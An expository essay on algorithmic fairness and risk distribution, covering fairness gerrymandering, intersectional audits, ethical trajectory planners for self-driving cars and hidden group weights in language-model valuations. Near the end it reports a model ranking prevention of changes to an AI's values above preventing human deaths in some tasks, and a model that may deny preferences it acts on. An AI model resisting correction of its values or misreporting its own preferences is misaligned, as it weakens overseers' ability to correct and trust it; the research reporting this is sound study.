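The collective utility model did not count the 32 units of inequality within A and B's neighbourhood. An agent that minimised only inequality between neighbourhoods would also prefer taking 4 from A and C to the mild tilt, even though taking 4 from A and C would make total inequality four times as high.

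Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, proposed splitting the unfairness of automated decisions, such as lending, into a part between groups and a part within them. In their example, two algorithms each say yes or no to the same ten people, who belong to three groups. A correct decision counts as a benefit of 1, an undeserved yes as 2 and an undeserved no as 0. The first algorithm makes four mistakes and has an unfairness score of 0.2, of which 0.025 is between groups. The second makes six mistakes and has a score of 0.3, but none of it is between groups because the mistakes cancel out within each group. Comparing only group averages would therefore favor the second algorithm, even though it makes more mistakes.

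Speicher and colleagues tested existing methods for making algorithms' decisions fair and found that they removed inequality between groups, but this was sometimes only a small fraction of total inequality. The methods could also increase inequality within groups so much that overall unfairness was worse than with ordinary training.

A designer who cares about both parts can add them, but should not penalise inequality alone, because that would again reward levelling down. One safe formula is

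score = sum of (each person's harm)² + sum of (group size × (group's average harm)²)

The first sum accounts for each person's loss, and the second accounts for harm concentrated in one group. Spread scores 32, taking 4 from A and C scores 48, Neighbourhood scores 64 and Concentrated scores 96. Taking 4 from everyone scores 128. Harming anyone more always raises the score, so the agent never gains by levelling down. The second sum has to include both neighbourhoods, or the members of the included one would count for more. The designer still has to choose how much weight to give the second sum, and the formula works only for groups the designer has thought of.

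### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) showed how a decision rule can treat every listed group equally and still treat some people very badly. Suppose a population is divided evenly by race and by gender, and an algorithm approves all black men, all white women and no one else. It approves half of black people, half of white people, half of men and half of women, but no black women or white men.

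The water network can have the same problem. Here each letter stands for a street of similar households. Streets A and B are in the north, and C and D are in the south. Owners live in A and C, and tenants live in B and D. If every household in A and D loses 4 and the others lose nothing, then northerners, southerners, owners and tenants all lose 2 on average. The collective utility model gives no penalty even if all four groups are on the list, although northern owners and southern tenants bear all the harm.

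An agent that minimises a score will choose this pattern, without anyone planning it, whenever it is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real datasets. A later survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports that common fairness methods often pass when auditors check each attribute separately but fail when they check combinations of attributes.

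Requiring fairness to every possible group is too strict, as Kearns and colleagues explain, because any algorithm that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Likewise, any unequal plan is unfair to the group of households it harms most.

Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include all small groups, such as every set of up to five people. Those sets include each person alone. A group's average harm can't exceed the harm to its most harmed member, so any group that triggers the penalty has a member who would trigger it alone, and the larger groups on the list are redundant. In the example of the 1,000 victims, if the agent already knows who they will be, each suffers 0.99 more than the average person. Whether the agent incurs the penalty then depends on β, and not on whether the victims are scattered or all belong to one minority. The rule has become a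 measure over individuals and no longer distinguishes between those two cases, which was the reason for introducing it.

As a middle course, Kearns and colleagues propose protecting every group that a simple rule can pick out from a fixed set of attributes. In one test they used 18 attributes and covered every group they could define by applying a cut-off to a weighted sum of those attributes. They prove that finding a mistreated group among so many is equivalent to a learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often handle it well in practice.

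Their algorithm treats the task as a game. A "Learner" proposes a way of making decisions, an "Auditor" finds the group those decisions treat worst, and the Learner adjusts its proposal. On the dataset with 18 attributes, this produced decisions that were approximately fair across the protected groups and still usefully accurate. A repair agent could use the same procedure on its plans. Someone would still have to choose the attributes, and a street missing from the agent's data would remain unprotected.

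A similar question arises with maps, because any boundary creates groups. Boyce and colleagues compared squares about 810 metres wide with census tracts, which contain roughly 4,000 people each. They note that reducing differences between areas of equal size favours the most polluted places, however few people live there, while reducing differences between areas of equal population can favour crowded places that are less polluted. They expected pollution to vary little within a tract, and their results confirmed it. A water cut can affect one house but not the next, so a repair agent would need much smaller units.

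### Small and overlapping groups

Each added attribute makes the groups smaller. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 1,024 groups, which in a town of 10,000 would average about ten people each. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that estimates for such small groups become meaningless.

Suppose each resident has an independent 1% chance of suffering 1 unit of harm, and an auditor flags any group whose average harm is at least 0.05 above the expected 0.01. A group of 25 is flagged if two or more members are harmed, which happens about 2.6% of the time. If the auditor checks 1,000 such groups, about 26 will look mistreated by chance. A group of 2,500 would almost never be flagged by chance, but a real excess below 0.05 could go unnoticed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticizes fixed thresholds in general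 for this reason. An agent that uses expected harm avoids the effect of luck on outcomes, but its predictions for a small group may be based on just as little data.

One method the paper discusses multiplies a group's disparity by the group's share of the population. For the minority of 5,000 who suffer all 1,000 harms, that gives 0.19 × 0.05, or 0.0095. If one person suffers 1 unit of harm and nobody else suffers any, the result is about 0.00001. The weighting reduces false alarms, but it leaves the smallest groups with almost no protection. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* warns against metrics that "lower the fairness bar" to make estimation possible.

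Auditors also have to decide which kind of harm they are looking for. Suppose southern owners lose 1 unit, living in the north adds 1, and being a tenant adds 1. We would then expect northern tenants to lose 3. If they actually lose 5, the other 2 units come from the combination. Theories of intersectionality, which are about people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, focus especially on this extra harm. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* tested existing metrics on artificial data and found that they responded more to harms that add up, and often missed those that arise only from a combination.

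*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) presents a method for isolating the extra part. It predicts how a language model would treat people with two identities if the effects of each simply added up, then measures how far the actual treatment differs from that prediction. The researchers used 10,000 invented Indian personas with six attributes, including caste and religion, and tested the 738 pairs of identities that at least 50 personas shared. This test helps find the cause of a harm, but a penalty should still count all 5 units, since a northern tenant is no better off if the harm is additive.

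### What incident reports can show

Records of past harm could help a designer decide which groups to list. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) used a language model to analyse 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems allegedly did harm. The analysis identified 1,513 harmed subjects and the identity categories that applied to them, with 98% accuracy. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Harm was up to three times higher at some intersections of identity categories, including adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

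The study gives good evidence that a list limited to race and gender would miss many of the people AI systems harm. The threefold figure doesn't measure how much more likely an adolescent girl is to suffer harm, because the database doesn't record how many people of each kind used or encountered the systems. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that the database's entries come mainly from news reports. The database also accepts alleged harms and near misses, and sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. If journalists covered 30% of the harms to one group and 10% of those to another, equal rates of harm would look like a threefold difference.

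Incident counts for political elites most clearly need caution, because the media are more likely to report a faked video of a minister than one of a shop assistant. Trends over time have the same weakness. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that rising numbers of incidents partly reflect closer media attention.

Companies' own disclosures don't fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved to the US securities regulator. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either beforehand or in its next regular filing. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because such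 harms fall on everyone, so no single victim can hold the company to account.

Incident records may understate harm that many people share. A household that loses 8 might complain to a newspaper, while four households that lose 2 each might not bother. A designer who relied on these records would learn about Concentrated but not Spread.

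## What happens when a self-driving car plans by how risk is shared?

A self-driving car between a truck and a cyclist can make its passengers safer by keeping further from the truck, but this puts the cyclist in more danger. Such choices are much more common than emergencies in which the car has to hit somebody. Engineers have built planners that estimate these risks and penalise inequality between them, so driving is the most developed test so far of an agent whose penalties depend on who bears the harm.

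*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents the planner that later work builds on or responds to. The paper appeared in a journal in 2023.

### From a trajectory to a list of risks

Ten times a second, the planner generates a range of possible trajectories for the next two seconds. A neural network predicts where each nearby road user might go, and the planner uses these predictions to work out how likely each trajectory is to end in a collision. It then estimates how badly each person would be hurt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies:

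risk = probability of collision × harm

The harm figure is the probability of a serious injury, estimated from US crash records. It depends mainly on how much a road user's speed changes in the crash:

A's change in speed = relative speed × B's mass / (A's mass + B's mass)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The model also assigns more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than to people in cars for the same change in speed, because they have no vehicle to protect them.

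A given amount of harm counts equally whoever bears it, so the planner gives no group extra weight. The cyclist's risk is higher only because the same collision would injure a cyclist more. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age, sex and quality of life, in line with ethics committees and the law in many countries. But a model without age underestimates the danger to old people, because an impact that bruises a 30-year-old may break an 80-year-old's hip. Hölzer (2025) points out in *Enter Technico* that current systems cannot reliably detect age or sex, so in practice the planner may have to leave them out anyway.

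In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side looked worse than identical impacts on the other side because the driver's seat is more often occupied. Geisslinger and colleagues corrected this bias by making the model symmetrical, so that the planner would not treat a hit on the front passenger's side as less harmful.

If at least one trajectory keeps risk within a maximum acceptable level, the planner discards all those that exceed it before comparing costs, so saving time can't justify exceeding the limit. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner compares them only by the risk cost described below, leaving out time and comfort.

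In the doctoral thesis *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) tested the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtook when there was no limit and stayed behind when the limit was very strict. But a stricter limit does not always make driving safer. When Geisslinger added limits to a planner that otherwise ignored risk, a limit of 0.0001 reduced the average risk by about a third, while a limit of 0.000001 reduced it by only a fifth.

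### Adding up the risks

The planner combines the risks on each trajectory as follows:

risk cost = w₁ · average risk + w₂ · average difference + w₃ · (greatest harm)^γ − (w₁/n) · Σ rᵢRᵢ

The average risk is the utilitarian part. The average difference, taken over every pair of risks, penalises inequality. The greatest harm is the worst injury that anyone could suffer on that trajectory, however unlikely it is, and the exponent γ shrinks this term to a size similar to the others. The last term takes off part of the risk to anyone responsible for the danger. Here n is the number of risks, Rᵢ is the risk to person i, and rᵢ is that person's responsibility, from 0 to just under 1. (The preprint mistakenly prints the average risk again in place of the last term. The formula here is the corrected one from Geisslinger's thesis.)

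Suppose the car can either pass close to the cyclist or move towards the truck to leave more room. To keep the example simple, we count only the cyclist's risk from the car and the passengers' risk from the truck, both in thousandths.

| | Close | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 2% × 0.5 = 10 | 0.8% × 0.5 = 4 |
| Risk to the passengers | 0.25% × 0.4 = 1 | 2% × 0.4 = 8 |
| Average risk | 5.5 | 6 |
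| Difference | 9 | 4 |
| Greatest harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average + difference | 14.5 | 10 |

A selfish planner would pass close, because its passengers' risk is then 1 instead of 8. A planner that minimised the average would also pass close, because the average is then slightly lower. The greatest harm is the same either way. The car leaves more room if the average and the difference have equal weights and nobody is responsible for the danger.

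Equal weights also reward levelling down. Suppose a third trajectory leaves the passengers' risk at 8 and raises the cyclist's from 4 to 8. It helps nobody, but the planner prefers it to Wide because its average of 8 and difference of 0 give a total of 8, compared with 10 for Wide. Weighting the average by w₁ and the difference by w₂ gives a rank-weighted sum in which the lowest risk has a weight of (w₁ − 2w₂)/n. Whenever w₂ is more than half of w₁, this weight is negative, and the planner can lower the total by putting the safest person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their 2022 simulations.

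Geisslinger later took the weights from an online survey. In each of nine questions, respondents chose between two options that gave two people different probabilities and amounts of harm. The mean weights from 247 respondents were about 0.53 for the average, 0.12 for the difference and 0.35 for the greatest harm. With these weights, Wide still beats Close, with 3.7 against 4.0 before adding the term they share, and the levelling-down trajectory comes last at 4.2. Most respondents were young German men, so the weights don't represent the public. Geisslinger also notes that the answers varied so much that their mean is a compromise and doesn't show agreement.

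### Responsibility for the danger

The responsibility term is the only part of the formula that breaks anonymity. Suppose the cyclist has run a red light and has a responsibility of 0.5. With the survey weights, the costs become 2.7 for Close and 3.1 for Wide, so the car now passes close. Any responsibility above about 0.21 changes its choice.

Geisslinger and colleagues consider three grounds for responsibility. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates the area each road user could legally reach, and a road user may be responsible for a possible collision with the car outside that area. The second is having had room to avoid the collision, as when one vehicle runs into another from behind. The third is the danger a vehicle brings to the road. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small amount of responsibility however well they drive, and the amount rises with the vehicle's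 mass. This third ground does work as a group weight, and the justification is that there would be hardly any road deaths without motor vehicles.

There is a case for such a term. Temkin's egalitarianism makes an exception for people's own faults and choices, and running a red light is usually a choice. The term might also deter pedestrians who would step in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. Hölzer cites a survey by Bigman and Gray in which 53.1% of respondents preferred to spare people who obeyed the rules, even though equal treatment was an option.

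But a car's sensors provide too little information to judge fault well. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that someone who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker. A vehicle that swerves may be avoiding another that the sensors can't detect. Geisslinger and colleagues also did not settle how much responsibility each offence should carry. A cyclist who runs a red light has not agreed to a greater chance of serious injury, and giving the cyclist's risk less weight is harder to defend when the offence is minor and the possible injury is grave.

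Geisslinger wants the planner to take responsibility into account without punishing anyone, so it should never try to increase a responsible person's risk. The last term is divided by n for this reason. Without that division, a responsibility above one half would give a person's risk a negative weight in a two-person case. Even with the division, the difference term can still reward raising the lowest risk. With the survey weights, this happens if the person with the lowest risk has a responsibility above about 0.55. Applying the responsibility discount inside the difference term would not solve the problem. A safer fix would be to bar any trajectory that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's or serving the journey.

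### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which left risk out when scoring possible paths. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to others were lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone.

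Geisslinger's thesis repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also tested the first three terms separately. The table gives the total harm in simulated collisions. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to all other road users minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | The car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
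| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Difference only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three terms | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the planner with all three terms more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Harm to the car and to people in other vehicles rose slightly, and total harm barely changed.

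Most of the benefit to pedestrians and cyclists came from counting their risk at all, not from the terms that respond to how risk is shared. Minimising the average alone reduced their harm from 3.41 to 1.58. Adding the other two terms lowered it only to 1.50 and raised total harm from 14.90 to 15.21. The difference term does protect them when it has enough weight. Used alone, it reduced their harm to 0.89, the lowest figure, but total harm was about a third higher than when minimising the average alone.

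These comparisons rest on few accidents, and Geisslinger and colleagues warn that the accident data are limited. The difference between 1.58 and 1.50 could easily be chance. Many of the scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so the totals are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, which made some collisions unavoidable. This is also why neither evaluation tested the responsibility term, since it would make little sense to blame a simulated driver for failing to brake when the simulation doesn't allow it.

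Road users' interests conflict less than those in the water network, where the totals are fixed. A collision usually involves at least two parties, so making it less likely helps everyone involved. In Geisslinger's simulations, the average risk, the difference in risk and the car's own risk tended to rise and fall together. Different planners usually chose similar trajectories, and small differences in position accounted for the differences in harm.

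### Do the principles belong together?

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticises the planner's use of ethical principles. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), it argues that some of the principles are out of context and that they can directly conflict in some scenarios.

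Geisslinger's thesis offers a defence against the charge of conflict, though it does not present this as a reply to them. It uses three hypothetical choices to show that each principle goes wrong by itself:

- The average favours a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to one person over a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 to each of two people.
- The difference favours certain and extreme harm to two people over a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 to one of them.
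- The greatest harm favours certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to each person.

Geisslinger concludes that a planner needs several principles because they conflict. This is reasonable, since someone can value both safety and equality without contradiction, but a weighted sum still requires someone to decide how much each principle counts. That choice can matter a great deal, because in some of the simulated scenarios the trajectories that were best under different principles were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

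The objection that principles are taken out of context is harder to answer for the greatest-harm term. Geisslinger and colleagues trace this term to Rawls, who wanted the basic institutions of society to benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. The planner applies the idea to the worst injury that might occur in the next two seconds and ignores how likely it is. A person with a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury then counts as worse off than someone who will certainly suffer a moderate one. Although the term is meant to give priority to the worst off, a planner that used it alone did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did.

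### Later planners

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained an agent, EthicAR, by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. EthicAR receives rewards for speed, progress and arriving safely. EthicAR is also trained to keep a separate cost below a set limit. That cost combines the average risk, the difference in risk and the greatest harm, with no term for responsibility. Because dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, the training method replays the most informative ones more often.

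Li and Okhrin tested the agent on 75 real-world scenarios not used in training. The table shows the average risks under the strictest limit. The standard agent had no such limit and used a simpler training method.

| Agent | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, counting only its own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

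Counting everyone's risk was also associated with a lower risk to the car itself, and Li and Okhrin suggest that considerate driving protects the driver too. In one scenario, with a cyclist ahead and dense oncoming traffic, EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist while the other agents tried to overtake. The pattern was not consistent, though, because the selfish version of EthicAR had the lower risk to itself under the loosest limit. Li and Okhrin also tested two simpler versions of the learning method under three limits each. In five of those six comparisons, the agent trained on everyone's risk put others in more danger than its selfish counterpart did, so a well-chosen cost is not enough if the agent fails to learn from it. The tests also don't show what the difference term contributed, because the selfish agents left out both that term and others' risk.

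In a February 2026 paper, Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. When the car overtakes another driver through that driver's blind spot, for example, it can track the other vehicle well, but the other driver can't predict what the car will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore estimates two risks for each pair of road users, one from each side's point of view. An "egoistic" version minimises the car's own risk, an "altruistic" version minimises the risk to others, and a "collective" version minimises the average of the two.

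Each version drove the car through 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at T-junctions, with some merging and motorway traffic. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how well they could predict the car. The altruistic version performed worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

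This planner sometimes lowers the risk to others, but it only averages risks and doesn't penalize inequality between them. Risk shifted from others to the car because the planner started counting other people's risk. This matches the result for Geisslinger's average-only planner, and neither result shows that penalizing inequality would have helped.

The percentages describe estimated risks, not injuries, and a road user's estimated risk rises when the car becomes harder to predict. Some of the reduction may therefore come from more predictable driving, which is valuable but not the same as a lower chance of being hurt. Tolksdorf and colleagues set other road users' uncertainty by hand at three levels, because models that could estimate it are at an early stage. As in the earlier simulations, other vehicles did not react to the car.

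### What German, EU and UN rules allow

Geisslinger's thesis compares the planner with guidance from a German ethics committee and an EU expert group, and with EU legislation of August 2022. The German committee puts people before property and animals, and forbids distinctions by age or sex and the sacrifice of bystanders. The EU expert group recommends correcting inequalities in vulnerability between road users and using shared ethical principles to distribute risk. The EU legislation prohibits a fully automated vehicle from ranking the lives of people outside it below those of people inside, so a selfish planner conflicts with that rule.

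The German committee's ban on weighing lives against each other is the hardest requirement for any planner that adds up risks. According to Geisslinger, programming a car to minimise casualties may be justified if it reduces every road user's risk to the same extent. Geisslinger considers the requirement met, but the simulations only partly support this. Compared with the standard planner, the planner with all three terms reduced harm to the car by 23%, to other vehicles by 51%, and to pedestrians and cyclists by 81%. Compared with the selfish planner, it increased harm to two of the groups. Whether it meets the requirement therefore depends on which planner it is compared with and how literally one reads "to the same extent".

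Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority, and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, R157, is more specific about emergencies. Hölzer explains that it allows a car to swerve only if all of these conditions hold:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the passengers and everyone else.
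- It does not cause a collision with another road user in the car's path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

These conditions are stricter than a weighted sum. A planner that only adds up risks could swerve towards one person to spare two others, but R157 would not allow a swerve that caused a new collision, even if it reduced the total harm.

Hölzer, who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that cars should brake by default when a crash is imminent. Swerving may take the car onto an unfamiliar surface or towards people its sensors have missed, so the car can't reliably tell whether swerving would reduce the harm. The argument is strong in emergencies, at least until cars can estimate those risks much better. It doesn't settle how much room the car should leave a cyclist, or how fast it should pass, when no crash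 is imminent.

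## How do unjustified group weights get in, and how can they be kept out?

Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner to give less weight to harm to people responsible for a danger. They wrote this weighting into the formula, where anyone can find it and object to it. Other group weights are harder to find because they enter through the figures an agent uses for harm, so someone who inspects only the aggregation rule will miss them.

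### What makes a weight unjustified?

Suppose the repair agent counts every loss in the northern neighbourhood at 1.5 times its size. People could make three complaints about this weight:

- It tracks who people are, and not what they need, how exposed they are or what they are responsible for.
- Nobody accountable chose it.
- The people it affects had no way to contest it.

Northern residents might defend the weight by saying that more of them use dialysis machines at home, which need a lot of water. Suppose 10 of 100 northern households have a machine and 2 of 100 southern households do. The weight then favours 90 northern households that have no machine and does nothing for the two southern households that have one. Entering a larger loss for every household on dialysis would protect all 12, and it would not be a group weight, because those households do lose more.

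A weight can match need and still lack authority. If an engineer picked a sensible weight of 1.5 and told nobody, southern residents could not object. A town council might also vote in public for a weight that doesn't match need, simply because most voters live in the north.

Moral theories differ on which complaints are decisive. Utilitarians mainly want weights that convert something else, such as money, into wellbeing. Prioritarians also give extra weight to harms to people whose wellbeing is low, whichever group they belong to. Temkin's egalitarianism lets responsibility affect the weights, whereas a utilitarian would discount harm to a reckless person only if doing so prevented more harm. Someone who values democratic procedure above all may accept the council's vote, but a believer in individual rights will reply that a majority can't vote to make harm to the minority count for less.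 People who think society owes redress for past wrongs may even defend a weight on group membership itself. But none of these views supports a weight that nobody decided on and that has nothing to do with need, conduct or past wrongs.

### Harm measured in money

An agent can compare different kinds of harm by putting a price on each, and economists often base the price on what people would pay to avoid the harm. Like the compensation in the Kaldor-Hicks test, that amount usually rises with income. Suppose household A has half the national median income and household B has the median. Both would suffer equally from a night without water, but A would pay £10 to avoid it and B would pay £20. If an agent has to cut off one of them and minimises the money value of the damage, it cuts off A. An inequality-averse formula that squares each loss makes this worse, because the two losses then count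 as 100 and 400.

If willingness to pay is proportional to income, pricing harm this way weights each person's suffering by their income. A household on a tenth of B's income then counts for a tenth as much. This can happen even if the designer doesn't intend it and thinks of the prices simply as data.

For risks of death, governments can avoid the problem by using a single average. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending and regulation, bases the value of preventing a death on representative samples of the population. A small cut in a poor person's risk therefore counts as much as the same cut in a rich person's. HM Treasury warns against using the figure in emergencies or rescues because it values small changes in risk, not lives. The figure therefore gives an agent no basis for choosing whom to save from a flood.

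### Putting people on one scale

An agent can also learn from people's choices which outcomes they prefer, but it can't learn a common unit for comparing their rewards. Multiplying all of B's rewards by 10 doesn't change the predictions about what B will choose, so the choices can't determine how much B should count in a sum. The designer has to put the rewards on one scale before adding them, and every way of doing so amounts to a set of weights.

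A simple method rescales each person's losses so that their best outcome is 0 and their worst is 1. Suppose the worst the agent could do to A is turn off a garden sprinkler, a true loss of 1, and the worst it could do to B is stop a dialysis machine, a true loss of 20. Both become 1 on the new scale. If the agent has to choose between turning off the sprinkler and halving the dialysis machine's water, a true loss of 10, it compares 1 with 0.5 and halves the water.

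Another method anchors everyone's scale to the same event. The designer might count a day without drinking water as a loss of 8 for any healthy adult, then ask people how other losses compare. The loss won't be exactly equal for everyone, but people can see the assumption and challenge it.

### Preferences that include prejudice

A designer who relies on preferences has to decide whether to count all of them. Suppose three of A's neighbours dislike A's family, and each would get 3 units of satisfaction from seeing its taps run dry. If the agent adds up everyone's satisfaction, the neighbours' 9 units turn A's loss of 8 into a net gain of 1, so a household gets less protection the more people dislike it.

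Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up wellbeing, thought such preferences should not count. He argued that utilitarian concern for other people rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. He therefore excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Excluding them requires a moral standard that doesn't come from people's preferences, although Harsanyi otherwise wanted to respect those preferences. It also requires judging motives, since a resident who wants the company to cut off A's illegal connection may resent A or may care about fairness.

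The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished between preferences about one's own life and "external" preferences about what other people get. If a measure leaves out all external preferences, the designer doesn't have to judge motives, but the measure excludes sympathy as well as spite. That matters little for a measure of harm, because the agent can still record each household's own losses. If someone's misfortune makes a friend ill with worry, the illness counts as the friend's own loss.

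Surveys about whom to protect can also introduce unjustified weights. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, people made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. On average, they favoured high-status people over low-status people and fit people over unfit people. The preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. If a designer used each country's answers as weights, cars would protect poor people least in the most unequal countries.

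The experiment also forced participants to choose between two groups. When Bigman and Gray's survey offered equal treatment as an option, most people chose it for potential victims who differed in traits such as sex or status. A forced choice can therefore make people look more prejudiced than they are. It also can't show whether someone who picks the executive over the homeless person would want a car to do so as a matter of policy.

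### Valuations in language models

A designer may ask a language model to estimate the harm an agent's actions would do. The model's estimates can contain group weights that nobody chose.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such weights with forced choices. They showed a model two outcomes and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in reverse order, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. Then they gave each outcome a utility, choosing the values that best predicted how often the model preferred one outcome to another. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country:

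utility of N lives = a · ln(N) + b

The values of a and b could differ between countries. These curves gave the number of lives in one country that the model treated as equal to one life in another.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, gave one life in Japan about the same weight as 10 in the United States. Both countries are rich, so need can hardly explain the gap. The model also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

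The ratio of ten to one depends on the shape of the curve as well as on the model's preferences between countries. If two countries have the same a, the ratio is exp((difference in b) / a). A difference of 2.3 times a gives a ratio of 10, and twice that difference gives 100. When the number of lives has less effect on a model's choices, a is smaller, and the same difference in b gives a larger ratio. But the forced choice alone can't explain a ratio of 10. A model that used nationality only to break ties would save two Americans rather than one Japanese person, so its ratio would be below 2.

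These are answers to hypothetical questions, and it is less clear how far they guide a model's actions. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities are linked to open-ended answers, but the questions did not test whether GPT-4o would send less aid to Americans.

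### Valuations that change with the task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether such valuations are stable. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. Each model faced the same choices with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. It could reason about the task before answering.

One experiment by Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes, including preventing a death in each of seven world regions. The broad order hardly changed from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96. For example, models consistently ranked saving a life above receiving money. But the ratios between utilities did change. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in each of the five settings. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged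 over the five models. Results for individual models ranged from 1.69 for the smallest model to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The factor of 2.47 covers all kinds of outcomes, so it doesn't describe how much the relative value of lives in two countries varied. It also compares utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared numbers of lives, and GPT-4o was not one of the five models. The study therefore doesn't refute the ten-to-one finding for GPT-4o, but it gives good reason to doubt that such a ratio would be the same in another task.

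The results for human lives are more directly relevant. Trhlik and colleagues calculated the correlation between each model's rankings in the two settings where those rankings differed most. For outcomes that involved saving lives or adding years of life, the correlation averaged 0.71, the lowest of the six categories. It differed widely between models, at 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.42 for the Chinese model Qwen. The monetary value of a life varied by a factor of about 1.9 in the median case.

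Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less stable on a question about its own future. For six of the seven regions, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

Rewording the questions had much less effect than changing the task. In a separate experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as how interesting their cultures were. For one model, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons between settings, compared with 10% for rewording the questions and 5% for changing the randomness of its answers. So a designer can't fix a biased estimator by measuring its weights once, in a neutral questionnaire, and dividing them out, because the correction may be wrong when the model plans water repairs.

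### What an hour is worth

Such weights also enter through ordinary tasks. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (October 2026), He, Goethals and colleagues asked five models whether a user should accept a payment of between $1 and $25 for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They varied only the user's country, across 193 countries. For each country, they estimated the payment at which a model switched from advising the user to refuse to advising them to accept.

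The required payment was highest for Europeans in all five models and lowest for Africans in four. The exception was Mistral Large 3, where it was lowest for South Americans. Across the models, the payment averaged $12.20 for Europeans and $7.50 for Africans. GLM-5.2 had the largest relative gap, at $6.30 for Europeans and $1.10 for Africans.

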